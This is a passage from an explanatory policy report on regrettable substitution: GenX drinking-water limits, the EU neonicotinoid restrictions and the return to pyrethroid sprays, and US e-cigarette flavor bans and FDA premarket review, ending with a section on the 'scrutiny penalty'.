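Dosunmu and colleagues also blame the manufacturers. In 1975, 3M confirmed that a fluorinated compound researchers had found in human blood matched PFOS, but it did not tell EPA that blood was contaminated until 1998. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty after EPA accused it of failing to report risk information about PFOA over two decades.

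Their main proposal is to evaluate substances before registering them, but GenX doesn't support it well. They write that EPA helped industry move to alternatives with little or no hazard data. For GenX, however, EPA had a month of animal data and ordered more. DuPont finished the crucial mouse study in 2010, and by 2013 a two-year study had found liver and pancreatic tumors in rats. EPA published its toxicity value in 2021. A stricter initial review would have helped less than using those results sooner and checking what the plant was discharging.

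### The limit on GenX in drinking water

EPA set the first federal limit on GenX in drinking water, 10 parts per trillion, in April 2024, about 15 years after the consent order. It also set a combined limit for mixtures of GenX and three other PFAS. Under the second Trump administration, the agency has tried to remove both limits. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that in September 2025 EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike them down, arguing that the agency itself had not followed the required procedure for public comment. The court refused in January 2026 to do so without a full hearing, and heard oral arguments in September.

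In May, EPA (2026) proposed to rescind the limits itself. A companion proposal would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give water systems until 2031 to meet them, two years longer than the current rule allows. Neither proposal was final as of November 21, 2026 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 10 parts per trillion limit still stands. If EPA finalizes the rescission, federal law will limit PFOA in tap water but not GenX, the chemical that replaced it, and the 2024 rule will no longer require water systems to test for GenX.

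## Return to older products: insecticides after the EU neonicotinoid restrictions

Most of the substitutes for BPA, PentaBDE and PFOA were newer or less tested than the chemicals they replaced. When the EU restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2013, many farmers sprayed more pyrethroids, a class that British growers of oilseed rape (canola) had relied on since the 1990s. Regulators already knew a great deal about pyrethroids, including how poisonous they are to aquatic life.

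### Coated seeds and the danger to bees

Neonicotinoids are chemical relatives of nicotine that overstimulate receptors in an insect's nerves. They act much more weakly on mammals, which helped them sell. They made up more than a quarter of global insecticide sales in 2014, according to *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management* (Kathage, Castañera and colleagues, 2017). About 60% of neonicotinoids go onto seeds or into the soil.

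Seed companies coat each seed with a small dose of neonicotinoid. As the seedling grows, it absorbs the insecticide and carries it to all its tissues, so the plant poisons insects that bite it during its most vulnerable weeks. The chemical also reaches the pollen and nectar. Some of the dose stays in the soil. According to *Neonicotinoids*, a study of how these chemicals spread, it can persist there, enter neighboring plants and contaminate surface water.

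French beekeepers blamed imidacloprid, the first neonicotinoid, for heavy losses in the mid-1990s, although the symptoms pointed more to a parasitic mite and its viruses. The evidence was much stronger in 2008, when more than 11,500 hives in Germany's Rhine valley showed signs of poisoning. Chemical analysis traced the poisoning to dust released during sowing from maize seed coated with clothianidin. *Selected neonicotinoids and associated risk for aquatic organisms* reports that four studies from 2012 also contributed significantly to the EU's decision, despite using excessive doses or unrealistic laboratory conditions.

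### The restrictions and the exemptions

From December 2013 the EU banned most uses of imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam on crops that attract bees, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflower. It restricted fipronil, an insecticide from another class, a few months later. Two other neonicotinoids, thiacloprid and acetamiprid, stayed on the market because they are less lethal to honeybees. *The Power of Drosophila melanogaster for Modeling Neonicotinoid Effects on Pollinators* explains that honeybees have an enzyme that breaks down thiacloprid efficiently but has little effect on imidacloprid.

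In 2018 EFSA found that any outdoor use of the three restricted neonicotinoids posed a high risk to bees, because the chemicals contaminate soil and water. The EU then banned their use in all fields (Food Ingredients First, *Bayer criticizes “wrong” EU neonicotinoid ban, while bee campaigners hail victory*, 2018).

EU law also lets national governments authorize an unapproved pesticide for up to 120 days if no other reasonable means can control a danger to crops. Romania allowed the restricted coatings on maize and sunflower seed every year from 2014 to 2016. After 2018 several governments did the same for sugar beet, which aphids infect with yellowing viruses. In January 2023, in a case from Belgium, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not use these exemptions for seed coatings that the EU has expressly prohibited.

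### What 800 farmers did

Kathage and colleagues surveyed 100 farmers in each of eight regions, all of whom had used one of the restricted insecticides. The farmers reported their insecticide use for two seasons before the restrictions and one season after. The researchers counted the insecticides each farmer had sprayed or applied to the soil, counting repeat applications separately.

That count leaves out seed coatings, so it overstates the increase in total treatments when farmers replaced a coating with a spray. The last column below roughly corrects for this by adding one treatment for each farmer who used coated seed.

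| Crop and region | Main response | Sprays and soil treatments, 2012 → 2014 | With coated seed counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, Aquitaine (France) | seed coated with thiacloprid | 0.61 → 0.88 | 1.5 → 1.8 |
| Maize, Aragon (Spain) | seed coated with thiacloprid | 0.03 → 0.24 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Maize, Lombardy (Italy) | little change, since Italy had banned the coatings in 2008 | 1.18 → 1.10 | 1.3 → 1.3 |
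| Oilseed rape, Czech Republic | uncoated seed, more spraying | 3.60 → 4.36 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Oilseed rape, Eastern Germany | uncoated seed, more spraying | 2.32 → 3.11 | 3.3 → 3.1 |
| Oilseed rape, East of England | uncoated seed, more spraying | 0.74 → 3.42 | 1.7 → 3.5 |
| Sunflower, Andalusia (Spain) | seed coated with tefluthrin, a pyrethroid | 0.15 → 0.11 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| Sunflower, Northern Great Plain (Hungary) | uncoated seed, more spraying | 0.23 → 0.85 | 1.2 → 0.9 |

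Farmers' responses depended on which other products were legal. Most who could buy seed with a different coating did so. Nearly all the others planted uncoated seed, and many sprayed more, mainly with pyrethroids. The share of growers using pyrethroids rose from 59% to 95% in the East of England and from 64% to 86% in Eastern Germany. Spraying also rose in the Czech Republic, but that increase began a year before the restrictions. Total treatments, including coated seed, doubled in the East of England, rose modestly in Aquitaine and hardly rose or fell elsewhere.

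About 80% of the oilseed rape growers thought protecting their crop now cost more. In Aquitaine, spending on insecticide applications rose from €19 to €29 a hectare, but in most other regions too few farmers answered the question for a reliable estimate. Yields changed slightly in some regions and not in others, but Kathage and colleagues drew no conclusion about the effect of the restrictions because many other things affect a harvest.

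### Oilseed rape in later years

The survey ended after one season, and the worst problems in British oilseed rape came later. The crop's main early pest there is the cabbage stem flea beetle, which attacks seedlings in autumn. *Investigating the status of pyrethroid resistance in UK populations* reports that adult beetles destroyed 2.7% of the national crop in 2014 and 5–14% in the worst-hit areas. Before that year, the beetle had typically reduced yields by about 1%.

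The area planted with oilseed rape in the UK then fell from 756,000 hectares in 2012 to 307,000 in 2021, according to *Potential of Entomopathogenic Nematodes to Control the Cabbage Stem Flea Beetle*. *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance* attributes the decline to the loss of neonicotinoid-coated seed. Many cabbage stem flea beetles were resistant to pyrethroids, the only permitted alternative. Britain went from exporting rapeseed oil to importing it, partly from countries where farmers still use neonicotinoids, so some of the harm may have moved abroad. Bees also lost a source of food as farmers planted less of this flowering crop.

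The restriction alone doesn't explain the decline in British oilseed rape. Farmers still grew 652,000 hectares of the crop in 2015, according to *Arthropod Pest Control for UK Oilseed Rape*, so more than three-quarters of the fall came after the first harvest without coated seed. In Sweden the same restriction had no discernible effect on the area planted or on yields per hectare. *An overview of agricultural neonicotinoid regulation in the EU* suggests that harsher winters and limited pest resistance to pyrethroids protected Swedish growers. The restriction appears to have harmed farming most where pyrethroids, the legal substitute, no longer worked well.

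The farming industry bases its case mainly on EU-wide estimates. A study commissioned by the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta estimated the average yield loss in oilseed rape at 4% and the cost to growers at $977 million between 2013 and 2017. The trade publication Seed World reports an average of 0.73 extra sprays per hectare. On the conservation side, Furlan argues that reliable data did not support some of the warnings about the restrictions in the media and in scientific papers. An average loss of 4% is consistent with the small yield changes in the farmer survey, but it does not show that some growers lost almost nothing while others gave up the crop.

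### Newer substitutes

Some farmers could also use the newer insecticides sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone, which act on the same nerve receptors as neonicotinoids, although their makers assign them to separate chemical classes. *Sensitivity of Buff-Tailed Bumblebee (Bombus terrestris L.) to Insecticides* found sulfoxaflor to be the second most toxic of the insecticides it compared, after imidacloprid and ahead of pyrethroids. Thiacloprid was less toxic than all of these. The EU withdrew thiacloprid in 2020, so the maize growers who had switched to it lost their replacement within six years. In 2022, the EU confined sulfoxaflor to greenhouses.

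*SYN‐A, a naturally derived synergist, restores pyrethroid efficacy* describes an additive that overcomes the beetles' resistance to pyrethroids. But the additive also harmed a parasitic wasp that helps control the beetles.

### Comparing toxicity instead of tonnage

The weight of insecticide that farmers use is a poor measure of harm, because insecticides vary widely in toxicity. *Reviewing neonicotinoid detection with electroanalytical methods* lists the dose of each neonicotinoid that kills half the honeybees that swallow it. By those figures, a gram of imidacloprid contains about 270 million such doses, and a gram of acetamiprid about 69,000.

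*Total applied toxicity* corrects for this. Researchers divide the amount of each pesticide by the level that regulators consider acceptable for a group of organisms, and then add up the results:

total applied toxicity = sum of (amount used ÷ acceptable level)

How pesticides rank by toxicity depends heavily on the group of organisms considered. *A systemic large-scale assessment of risks from pesticide use* (Bub, 2023) gives acceptable concentrations for fish of 3 nanograms per liter for the pyrethroid deltamethrin and 110 milligrams per liter for the neonicotinoid imidacloprid. By this measure, one kilogram of deltamethrin counts for as much as about 37,000 tonnes of imidacloprid. For bees, however, imidacloprid is among the most toxic insecticides.

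Bub and colleagues calculated the total applied toxicity of 292 pesticides used in Germany between 1995 and 2019, according to *Study on pesticide toxicity in Germany calls for action*, a summary by their university, RPTU. Re Soil Foundation (2023) reports that it tripled for fish, doubled for soil organisms and fell by about 20% for birds, mammals and other land vertebrates. Bub attributes the increase for fish to greater use of highly toxic pyrethroids. Toxicity for pollinators showed no trend, probably because of the neonicotinoid restrictions. In the United States, it rose considerably for pollinators between about 2004 and 2016 as farmers replaced older insecticides with neonicotinoids, even though the total weight of insecticide fell.

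This comparison suggests that the EU restrictions protected bees but did some harm to aquatic life. It can't establish this, because most of the German data come from before 2013 and farming in the two countries differs in many other ways. The results also depend on which toxicity measure the researchers use. Deltamethrin is 31 times as harmful to aquatic invertebrates as cypermethrin, another pyrethroid, when measured by EU regulatory thresholds, but cypermethrin is 2.7 times as harmful as deltamethrin in a standard test on water fleas.

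*Insect Decline*, a review of possible causes, argues that the overall toxic load of pesticides has been falling and doesn't correlate with the loss of flying insects. But a single overall figure can hide opposite trends, as the German results for fish and land vertebrates show.

The EU's risk indicators would be a poor way to judge whether switching to older insecticides reduced harm. They multiply the weight of each pesticide by a factor based on its legal status, which is 8 for most approved substances and 64 for unapproved ones. If farmers replaced ten tonnes of a banned neonicotinoid with ten tonnes of an approved pyrethroid, the indicator would fall by nearly 90%, from 640 to 80, regardless of the effect on bees or fish.

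### Who gained and who lost

In total applied toxicity, a gram of the same insecticide counts equally whether it coats a seed or is sprayed, but the two uses reach wildlife in different ways. A seed coating exposes bees to small doses in pollen and nectar for as long as the crop flowers, and residues in the soil can reach wildflowers. Farmers have to buy coated seed before they know whether pests will appear, whereas they can wait to spray until they see the pest. However, spray can drift onto hedges and into streams.

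Pyrethroid sprays are probably safer for bees than their toxicity suggests, because farmers spray against flea beetles in autumn, months before oilseed rape flowers. Pyrethroids were also less toxic than imidacloprid in the bumblebee tests. However, there is little direct evidence of a benefit, and *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance* notes that few data exist on whether pollinators in Britain or the EU are any healthier.

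Aquatic life was probably worse off in places where spraying rose sharply, such as the East of England. Pyrethroids are extremely toxic to fish and aquatic invertebrates, but they are hard to detect because farmers use small amounts and they appear in streams only briefly. How much worse off aquatic life was is uncertain because neonicotinoids also harm aquatic invertebrates.

The restrictions could benefit birds in two ways. *Comparative Sublethal Toxicity of Three Neonicotinoids in Red-Winged Blackbirds* explains that seed-eating birds pick up coated seeds left on the ground, which sometimes carry enough insecticide to kill them. Other birds eat the insects that neonicotinoids kill. Briefly's *With neonicotinoid pesticide ban, France's birds make a tentative recovery* describes a study that used volunteers' counts of 57 species at more than 1,900 French sites. Sites with neonicotinoid use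 had 12% fewer insect-eating birds than sites without it. By 2022, four years after the ban, populations of insect-eating birds had grown by 2–3%.

This recovery is small and may have other causes. Farms that used neonicotinoids may also have been more intensive in other ways. *The more pesticides, the fewer birds*, by the campaign group PAN Europe, reports a separate French study that linked pesticides in general to fewer birds, even after accounting for fertilizer and landscape. Still, there would be little reason to expect any recovery if the replacement insecticides were as bad for insect-eating birds as neonicotinoids.

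The effect on farm workers depends on which older product came back. Pyrethroids are less toxic to people than the organophosphates they had replaced in the 1990s, but more spraying means workers handle insecticides more. *Neonicotinoids* warns that the ban increased the use of chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate that may pose more severe risks than the restricted chemicals. In the farmer survey, its use rose from 52% to 74% among Czech oilseed rape growers and from 2% to 19% among maize growers in Aragon, but both increases began before the restrictions. Germany and the UK did not allow chlorpyrifos on oilseed rape, and the EU withdrew its approval in 2020.

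### Was the return to pyrethroids regrettable?

The neonicotinoid restrictions prompted the switch to pyrethroids, which did the same job, so harm is the only condition for regrettable substitution still in doubt. Pyrethroid spraying probably does less harm to bees than neonicotinoid coatings did, and more harm to fish. An overall judgment depends on how much weight is given to streams relative to bee colonies. *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides* concludes more generally that it is unclear how often pesticide bans end in regrettable substitution. For the EU as a whole, the evidence is too weak to call this switch regrettable. The case is strongest in eastern England, where farmers doubled their treatments with a product that was becoming less effective.

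Pyrethroids had been in use for decades, and regulators already had low limits for them in water, so more testing would have made little difference. The 2013 restriction covered particular insecticides because of their danger to bees, but it did not limit a switch to products more dangerous to other animals. A limit on the total toxicity that farmers could apply, or conditions on the extra spraying, would have addressed this problem more directly.

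### The French dispute over acetamiprid

France banned all neonicotinoids in 2018, including acetamiprid, which remains legal elsewhere in the EU. It later extended the ban to sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone because they work in the same way. Hazelnut and sugar beet growers objected that their European competitors could still use acetamiprid. In July 2025 the French parliament voted to allow it by exemption, and more than two million people signed a petition against the law. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down the provision that August because it set too few limits.

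Parliament tried again in 2026 with an emergency farm law that allows the conditional return of both acetamiprid and flupyradifurone. The National Assembly passed it in July by 296 votes to 224 (Delacroix, 2026, *Loi d'urgence agricole*). This time the Constitutional Council upheld the provision, according to *Acétamipride*, from the French parliamentary television channel LCP. The left-wing party La France insoumise proposed a repeal bill and placed it on the Assembly's agenda for October 29. LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission* reports that the economic affairs committee rejected the bill on October 21.

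A honeybee has to swallow roughly 3,000 to 4,000 times as much acetamiprid as any of the three banned neonicotinoids to get a lethal dose. But lethal doses don't measure damage to a bee's memory or sense of direction, or risks to people. In 2024 EFSA recommended cutting the acceptable daily intake of acetamiprid to a fifth of its previous level because of uncertainty about its effects on the developing brain. Whether France's stricter national ban helps bees also depends on what growers use instead of acetamiprid. If they spray pyrethroids on the same crops at the same time of year, the ban could leave bees worse off.

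## Return to a more harmful product: e-cigarette flavor bans and premarket review

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. Several American states have banned most flavored versions because the flavors appeal to teenagers, and some people who would have vaped appear to smoke instead. Judging the insecticide substitution required weighing harm to bees against harm to fish, but vaping and smoking affect the same person's health, and smoking is clearly worse. Surveys and sales records also cover both products, so researchers can estimate the diversion ratio.

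### How much worse smoking is

Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, cite expert estimates of how much vaping reduces quality-adjusted life expectancy, which weights years of life by health. The average estimate was 37% of the loss from smoking, and the median was 25%. By these estimates, smoking is about 2.7 times as harmful as vaping using the average, and 4 times as harmful using the median.

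The size of the gap in harm between smoking and vaping is uncertain, mainly because smoking has a much longer record. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) cites research that found smoking shortens life by 4.3 years on average. E-cigarettes became popular too recently for a comparable estimate, and many vapers have also smoked, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. E-cigarettes also vary, so a single figure may not fit both a tested cartridge and an untested disposable.

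### Smoking after the bans

San Francisco's ban on all flavored tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes, took effect in 2018. *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales* (Friedman, 2021) compared high school students there with students in seven other districts, using surveys from 2011 to 2019. A difference-in-differences analysis measures how the gap between places changes after one adopts a policy. Smoking in San Francisco and the other districts had followed similar trends until 2018. In the 2019 survey, 6.2% of the San Francisco students had smoked in the past month, compared with 2.8% in the other districts. After adjustments, the odds of smoking among San Francisco students were 2.24 times what the trend in the other districts implied.

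Critics objected that students had answered that survey before the city began enforcing the ban. According to *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, a review of the research, the critics also pointed to neighboring Oakland, where vaping and smoking reportedly fell after a partial ban, but did no formal analysis. Friedman replied that the study used the date the ban took effect, not the date enforcement began, and that the association held. This reply answers the criticism only if shops stopped selling flavored products before enforcement began. The study also has only one survey after the ban and no data on vaping, so it can't be used to calculate a diversion ratio.

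The 2024 study by Friedman and colleagues uses surveys of 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29 between 2016 and 2023, and bases its main estimates on 31 states with complete data. Compared with trends in other states, flavor bans reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2 points, which implies a diversion ratio (the rise in smoking divided by the fall in vaping) of 0.61. Weighting the sample to match the population raises the ratio to 0.88.

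Sales data also suggest that flavor bans shift some use from e-cigarettes to cigarettes. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, linked state and local bans to retail sales from January 2018 to March 2023. For every 0.7-milliliter e-cigarette pod that stores did not sell because of a ban, they sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes. By a common rule of thumb, a pod of that size replaces a pack of 20, so the diversion ratio would be 0.55 to 0.75. The data do not cover vape shops or online sellers, as the trade site Vaping360 noted of an earlier version. The true ratio would be higher if vapers moved to those sellers, because vaping would have fallen by less than the data show, and lower if the bans also cut sales there.

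Banning menthol cigarettes too, to remove the flavored option, might prevent only part of the increase in smoking. Menthol brands made up only 29% of the extra cigarettes, according to Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*. Canada had already banned menthol cigarettes when several provinces restricted flavored vapes, and Davis and colleagues estimate that the restrictions still increased cigarette sales there by 9.6%. Some of the difference in sales predated the restrictions, which weakens the causal claim, although a method that better matched the earlier trends gave an estimate of 21.5%.

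Davis and colleagues also estimate that people absorbed 2.7 to 10.6 milligrams less nicotine per person per month from vaping and 5.5 to 11 milligrams more from cigarettes. The ratio of the increase to the decrease could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

E-cigarette taxes raise prices without changing flavors, so studies of them help show whether flavors alone explain the shift to cigarettes. In a review of taxes, minimum ages and advertising limits, 16 of 18 studies found that the measures increased smoking. Michael Pesko, who wrote the review, also worked on several of the flavor studies, but other teams have reported similar results. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024) found that the bans reduced frequent vaping among high school students by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The shift to cigarettes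 was clearest at ages 18 to 20.

### Why the results differ

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, estimated the effects of six state bans separately by age and year. The ratios in the last column are their estimated change in smoking divided by their estimated change in vaping.

| Group and year | Change in vaping (points) | Change in smoking (points) | Implied diversion ratio |
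|---|---|---|---|
| High school, 2021 | −1.9* | +1.8 | 0.95 |
| High school, 2023 | −2.7* | +0.6* | 0.22 |
| Ages 18–24, 2022 | −6.7 | +2.7 | 0.40 |
| Ages 18–24, 2023 | −6.0* | +3.2 | 0.53 |
| Ages 25 and over, 2023 | −1.2 | +0.6* | 0.50 |

*Not statistically significant.

Young adults show the most consistent shift to smoking. High school students showed a shift in 2021 but not in 2023, and adults over 25 never showed a significant one. Older adults may have more settled habits. High school students cannot legally buy e-cigarettes of any flavor, so a sales ban changes less for them.

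Some studies found that smoking fell along with vaping. Cheng and colleagues cite studies of local restrictions in Minnesota and Massachusetts, and a study of adults aged 18 to 59. Several local rules in Massachusetts let adult-only stores keep selling flavored products, according to *A systematic review for the impacts of global approaches*. Adults there could keep vaping the flavor they liked, so they had less reason to smoke.

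Maryland's ban exempted menthol and the refillable devices that many adults prefer. The 2024 study of young adults found that both vaping and smoking fell there, but Cheng and colleagues found more smoking among people aged 18 to 24, so it's unclear whether the exemptions prevented a shift to cigarettes.

Many vapers change flavor. In New York, sales of tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes rose by 83.4% after the state's flavor ban, while total e-cigarette sales fell by 33.9%, according to *Early evidence of flavored tobacco product restrictions in Massachusetts and New York*. Enforcement also varies. Massachusetts was better prepared than most states because it had temporarily banned all e-cigarette sales in 2019 and many of its towns already restricted flavors. Vaping fell early there and stayed down.

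The estimated effect of the bans may depend even more on whether changes in smoking are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Among young adults in Cheng and colleagues' data, smoking fell from 12.1% to 6.3% between 2019 and 2023 in states without bans and from 6.7% to 3.8% in states with them. The drop was about three percentage points smaller in states with bans, but attributing that difference to the bans means assuming that smoking there would otherwise have fallen to about 1%. If it had instead fallen by the same proportion as in the other states, it would have reached 3.5%, and the bans would account for only about 0.3 points.

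This problem doesn't account for all the evidence. The San Francisco study compared odds and the Canadian study compared proportional changes, so neither depends on percentage points. The 2024 study of young adults got similar results after dropping the ten states with the highest smoking rates. Still, the diversion ratios from the state surveys could be much too high.

### Does total harm rise?

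Total harm rises if the diversion ratio times the relative harm exceeds 1. This table shows the product for three of the estimated ratios.

| Harm of vaping as a share of smoking's | Relative harm of cigarettes | Ratio 0.22 (high school, 2023) | Ratio 0.61 (ages 18–29) | Ratio 0.88 (ages 18–29, weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 37% | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
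| 75% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the estimates for young adults are right, the bans increased harm in that group under either expert figure. At a ratio of 0.61, a ban helps only if vaping is more than 61% as harmful as smoking. Among high school students in 2023, the bans show a small net benefit under both expert figures, but that ratio comes from two estimates that could each be due to chance. Someone who thinks vaping is a twentieth as harmful as smoking would oppose the bans at any of these ratios.

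The surveys count people who vape or smoke now, so they miss teenagers who would have started vaping later without a ban. At a ratio of 0.61, a ban adds 61 daily smokers for every 100 daily vapers it removes. If vaping does 37% as much harm as smoking, it takes 165 fewer vapers to offset 61 more smokers, so the ban would also have to keep another 65 people from ever taking up vaping, without any of them smoking instead. If vaping does 25% as much harm, the ban would have to keep another 144 people from starting.

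Vaping may also lead some young people to smoke. If 38% of the 100 people who gave up or avoided vaping would otherwise have started smoking, the ban would break even using the 37% figure. Not every extra smoker will smoke for life. People who quit before 35 live almost as long as those who never smoked, so the harm from the extra smoking depends heavily on whether these young adults quit.

### The case for flavor bans

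Supporters of the bans are mainly concerned about teenagers who would never have smoked. Without vaping, these teenagers would use no nicotine, so any harm from vaping isn't offset by a reduction in smoking. About 1.2 million American high school students vape, and 87.6% of middle and high school vapers use flavored products, according to figures cited by Cheng and colleagues. Nicotine is addictive, and research has linked it to cognitive and behavioral problems in the developing brain. Young people who vape are also more likely to smoke later, though some of them might have smoked anyway.

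It is also unclear how much adult smokers need flavors. *The impacts of e‐cigarette flavours*, an overview of systematic reviews, found that flavors may make vaping more appealing and seem less harmful, but the evidence on whether they help people quit smoking was inconclusive. Flavor bans have other benefits. *Flavored Tobacco Sales Restrictions Reduce Tobacco Product Availability and Retailer Advertising* reports less tobacco advertising in stores, and such advertising is a known cause of youth smoking.

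Finally, smoking kept falling in the states with bans. Even if the critics' estimates are right, the bans only slowed a decline already well under way, and the effect on high school students may have faded by 2023. A legislator could reasonably accept a few years of slower decline in smoking for a generation with less nicotine addiction, especially if the state also discourages smoking in other ways.

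This argument depends on the bans keeping young people from vaping, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* describes a study in which bans roughly halved the rate at which people aged 18 to 24 took up vaping. The study found no significant change among those aged 12 to 17, the group the bans are mainly meant to protect.

### What a premarket application must show

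Flavored e-cigarettes also need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2009 law created this requirement for new tobacco products, and the agency extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016. Cigarettes that were on the market before February 2007 are exempt.

Under the law quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.*, FDA may authorize a product only if its marketing would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In practice, a company has to show that its product helps adult smokers switch or quit without attracting teenagers (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). Being safer than a cigarette is not enough, because the product could still do net harm if it mainly attracted people who had never smoked.

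Makers of e-cigarettes already on sale had until September 9, 2020 to apply. In August 2021 FDA announced that flavored products would need trials or similar studies, and it soon began rejecting applications that lacked them. It denied applications for 55,000 flavored products that month, Courthouse News reports, and for more than a million over the year, according to National Law Review's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (No. 23-1038)* (2025). FDA said the companies had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people.

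Two makers of flavored liquids, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, sued, arguing that FDA had given them instructions and then rejected their applications for failing to follow different ones. Howe recounts in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and called this a "regulatory switcheroo". On April 2, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. It held that the denials were not arbitrary, but sent back the question of whether FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. The justices reviewed FDA's procedure, so the decision is not evidence that the denials improved health.

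### The move to unauthorized disposables

In early 2020, long before that ruling, FDA acted against cartridges in flavors other than tobacco and menthol but exempted disposable e-cigarettes, and teenagers quickly switched to them. Disposables gained more ground among young vapers in the United States than in Canada or England, according to *A systematic review for the impacts of global approaches*. Although disposables gained ground, the share of young American vapers who usually used the restricted flavors did not change significantly.

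The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that disposables grew from about 25% of e-cigarette unit sales in January 2020 to 52% in December 2022 in tracked stores, which do not include vape shops or websites. FDA had authorized very few disposables, so most of those sold were unauthorized. In the 2024 National Youth Tobacco Survey, more than a third of young vapers had used Elf Bar, an unauthorized Chinese brand.

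Researchers know much less about what these products contain, because their makers have not had to satisfy FDA about ingredients or emissions. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis tested seven disposables from three popular brands and found high levels of toxic metals in the vapor of some. One device released more lead in a day's use than nearly 20 packs of cigarettes. Seven devices can't represent a market of thousands, but the result shows that the experts' average for vaping may be too low for some of the products people switched to.

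### Authorizations and enforcement in 2026

FDA authorized its first menthol e-cigarettes in 2024 and its first fruit-flavored ones on May 5, 2026, when it authorized four products made by Glas. FDA (2026) called the decision an expansion of market access. An FDA memo released in June showed that smokers who used Glas's mango and blueberry vapes had not switched from cigarettes at significantly higher rates than those who used a tobacco flavor. The makers of the menthol products had shown such an advantage, but FDA wrote that Glas did not need to because young people were unlikely to use devices that each buyer has to unlock, Perrone reports. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network condemned the decision in *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026).

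By that reasoning, if age locks work, they weaken the link between flavors and teenage vaping, so a flavored product might no longer have to outperform a tobacco-flavored one to pass review. In August, FDA also authorized Juul2, a device with age verification, in tobacco and menthol flavors, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*.

In May FDA also issued guidelines that could let more unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto the market. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that senior officials in the agency's tobacco center did not know the decision was coming. Pediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July, arguing that the policy lets companies skip the review the law requires. Some states are setting their own limits, and the same month another appeals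 court refused to block a North Carolina law that bans the sale of certain e-cigarettes, according to Law360's *Split 4th Circ. Says NC Vape Sale Limits Pass Preemption Test*.

In late August the Fifth Circuit held that FDA's repeated rejections of flavored products amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment first. Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reports that FDA must reconsider the rule or adopt it properly. The decision covers more than 1.2 million products, according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026).

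Large tobacco companies are also challenging the review process. In September, subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds asked a court to overturn FDA's application rule. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, they argue that reviews run years past the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market. The companies would profit from faster approvals, but Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) also reports that FDA has a huge backlog and routinely misses the deadline. On September 28, FDA (2026) announced that it was considering changes to the rule.

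## Why the best-studied product often faces the strictest rules

In the United States, older cigarettes are exempt from the review that e-cigarettes must pass, even though smoking is clearly worse. How strictly a product is regulated doesn't always match how harmful it is, and sometimes depends on how much people know about it. The *scrutiny penalty* is the disadvantage a product suffers because its harms are better documented than its rivals', not because they are greater.

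A well-studied product can face strict rules without being penalized for having been studied. Suppose products of a certain kind cause an average of 10 illnesses per million users, and studies show that product A causes 30. Nobody has tested product B, which is of the same kind but otherwise unrelated to A, so the best estimate for B is the average, 10. A regulator then has a good reason to restrict only A.

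Suppose products A and B both cause 30 illnesses per million users, but researchers have studied only A. If the regulator restricts A and its users switch to B, A's maker loses its customers and just as many people fall ill.

The regulator has to decide before anyone knows B's true harm, so the two situations can look alike. How closely B resembles the studied product helps to tell them apart. In the earlier example of a close chemical relative, the studied product had a hazard score of 3 and the untested relative had an expected score of 2.6. A regulator who counts the unknown hazard as zero sees a difference of 3 points, when the expected difference is only 0.4. The other 2.6 points are the scrutiny penalty. For an unrelated substitute with an expected score of 1, the penalty is 1 point.

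### Acting only on positive findings

Under postmarket control, a regulator usually needs evidence of harm before acting, so an untested product can avoid restriction however harmful it is. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) cites a hair dye ingredient that caused mutations. Researchers reported in 1980 that its replacement, a close relative, caused them too. EPA's 2005 ratings of flame retardants had a similar bias. Chlorinated Tris scored worse than Firemaster 550's ingredients partly because it had been tested more.

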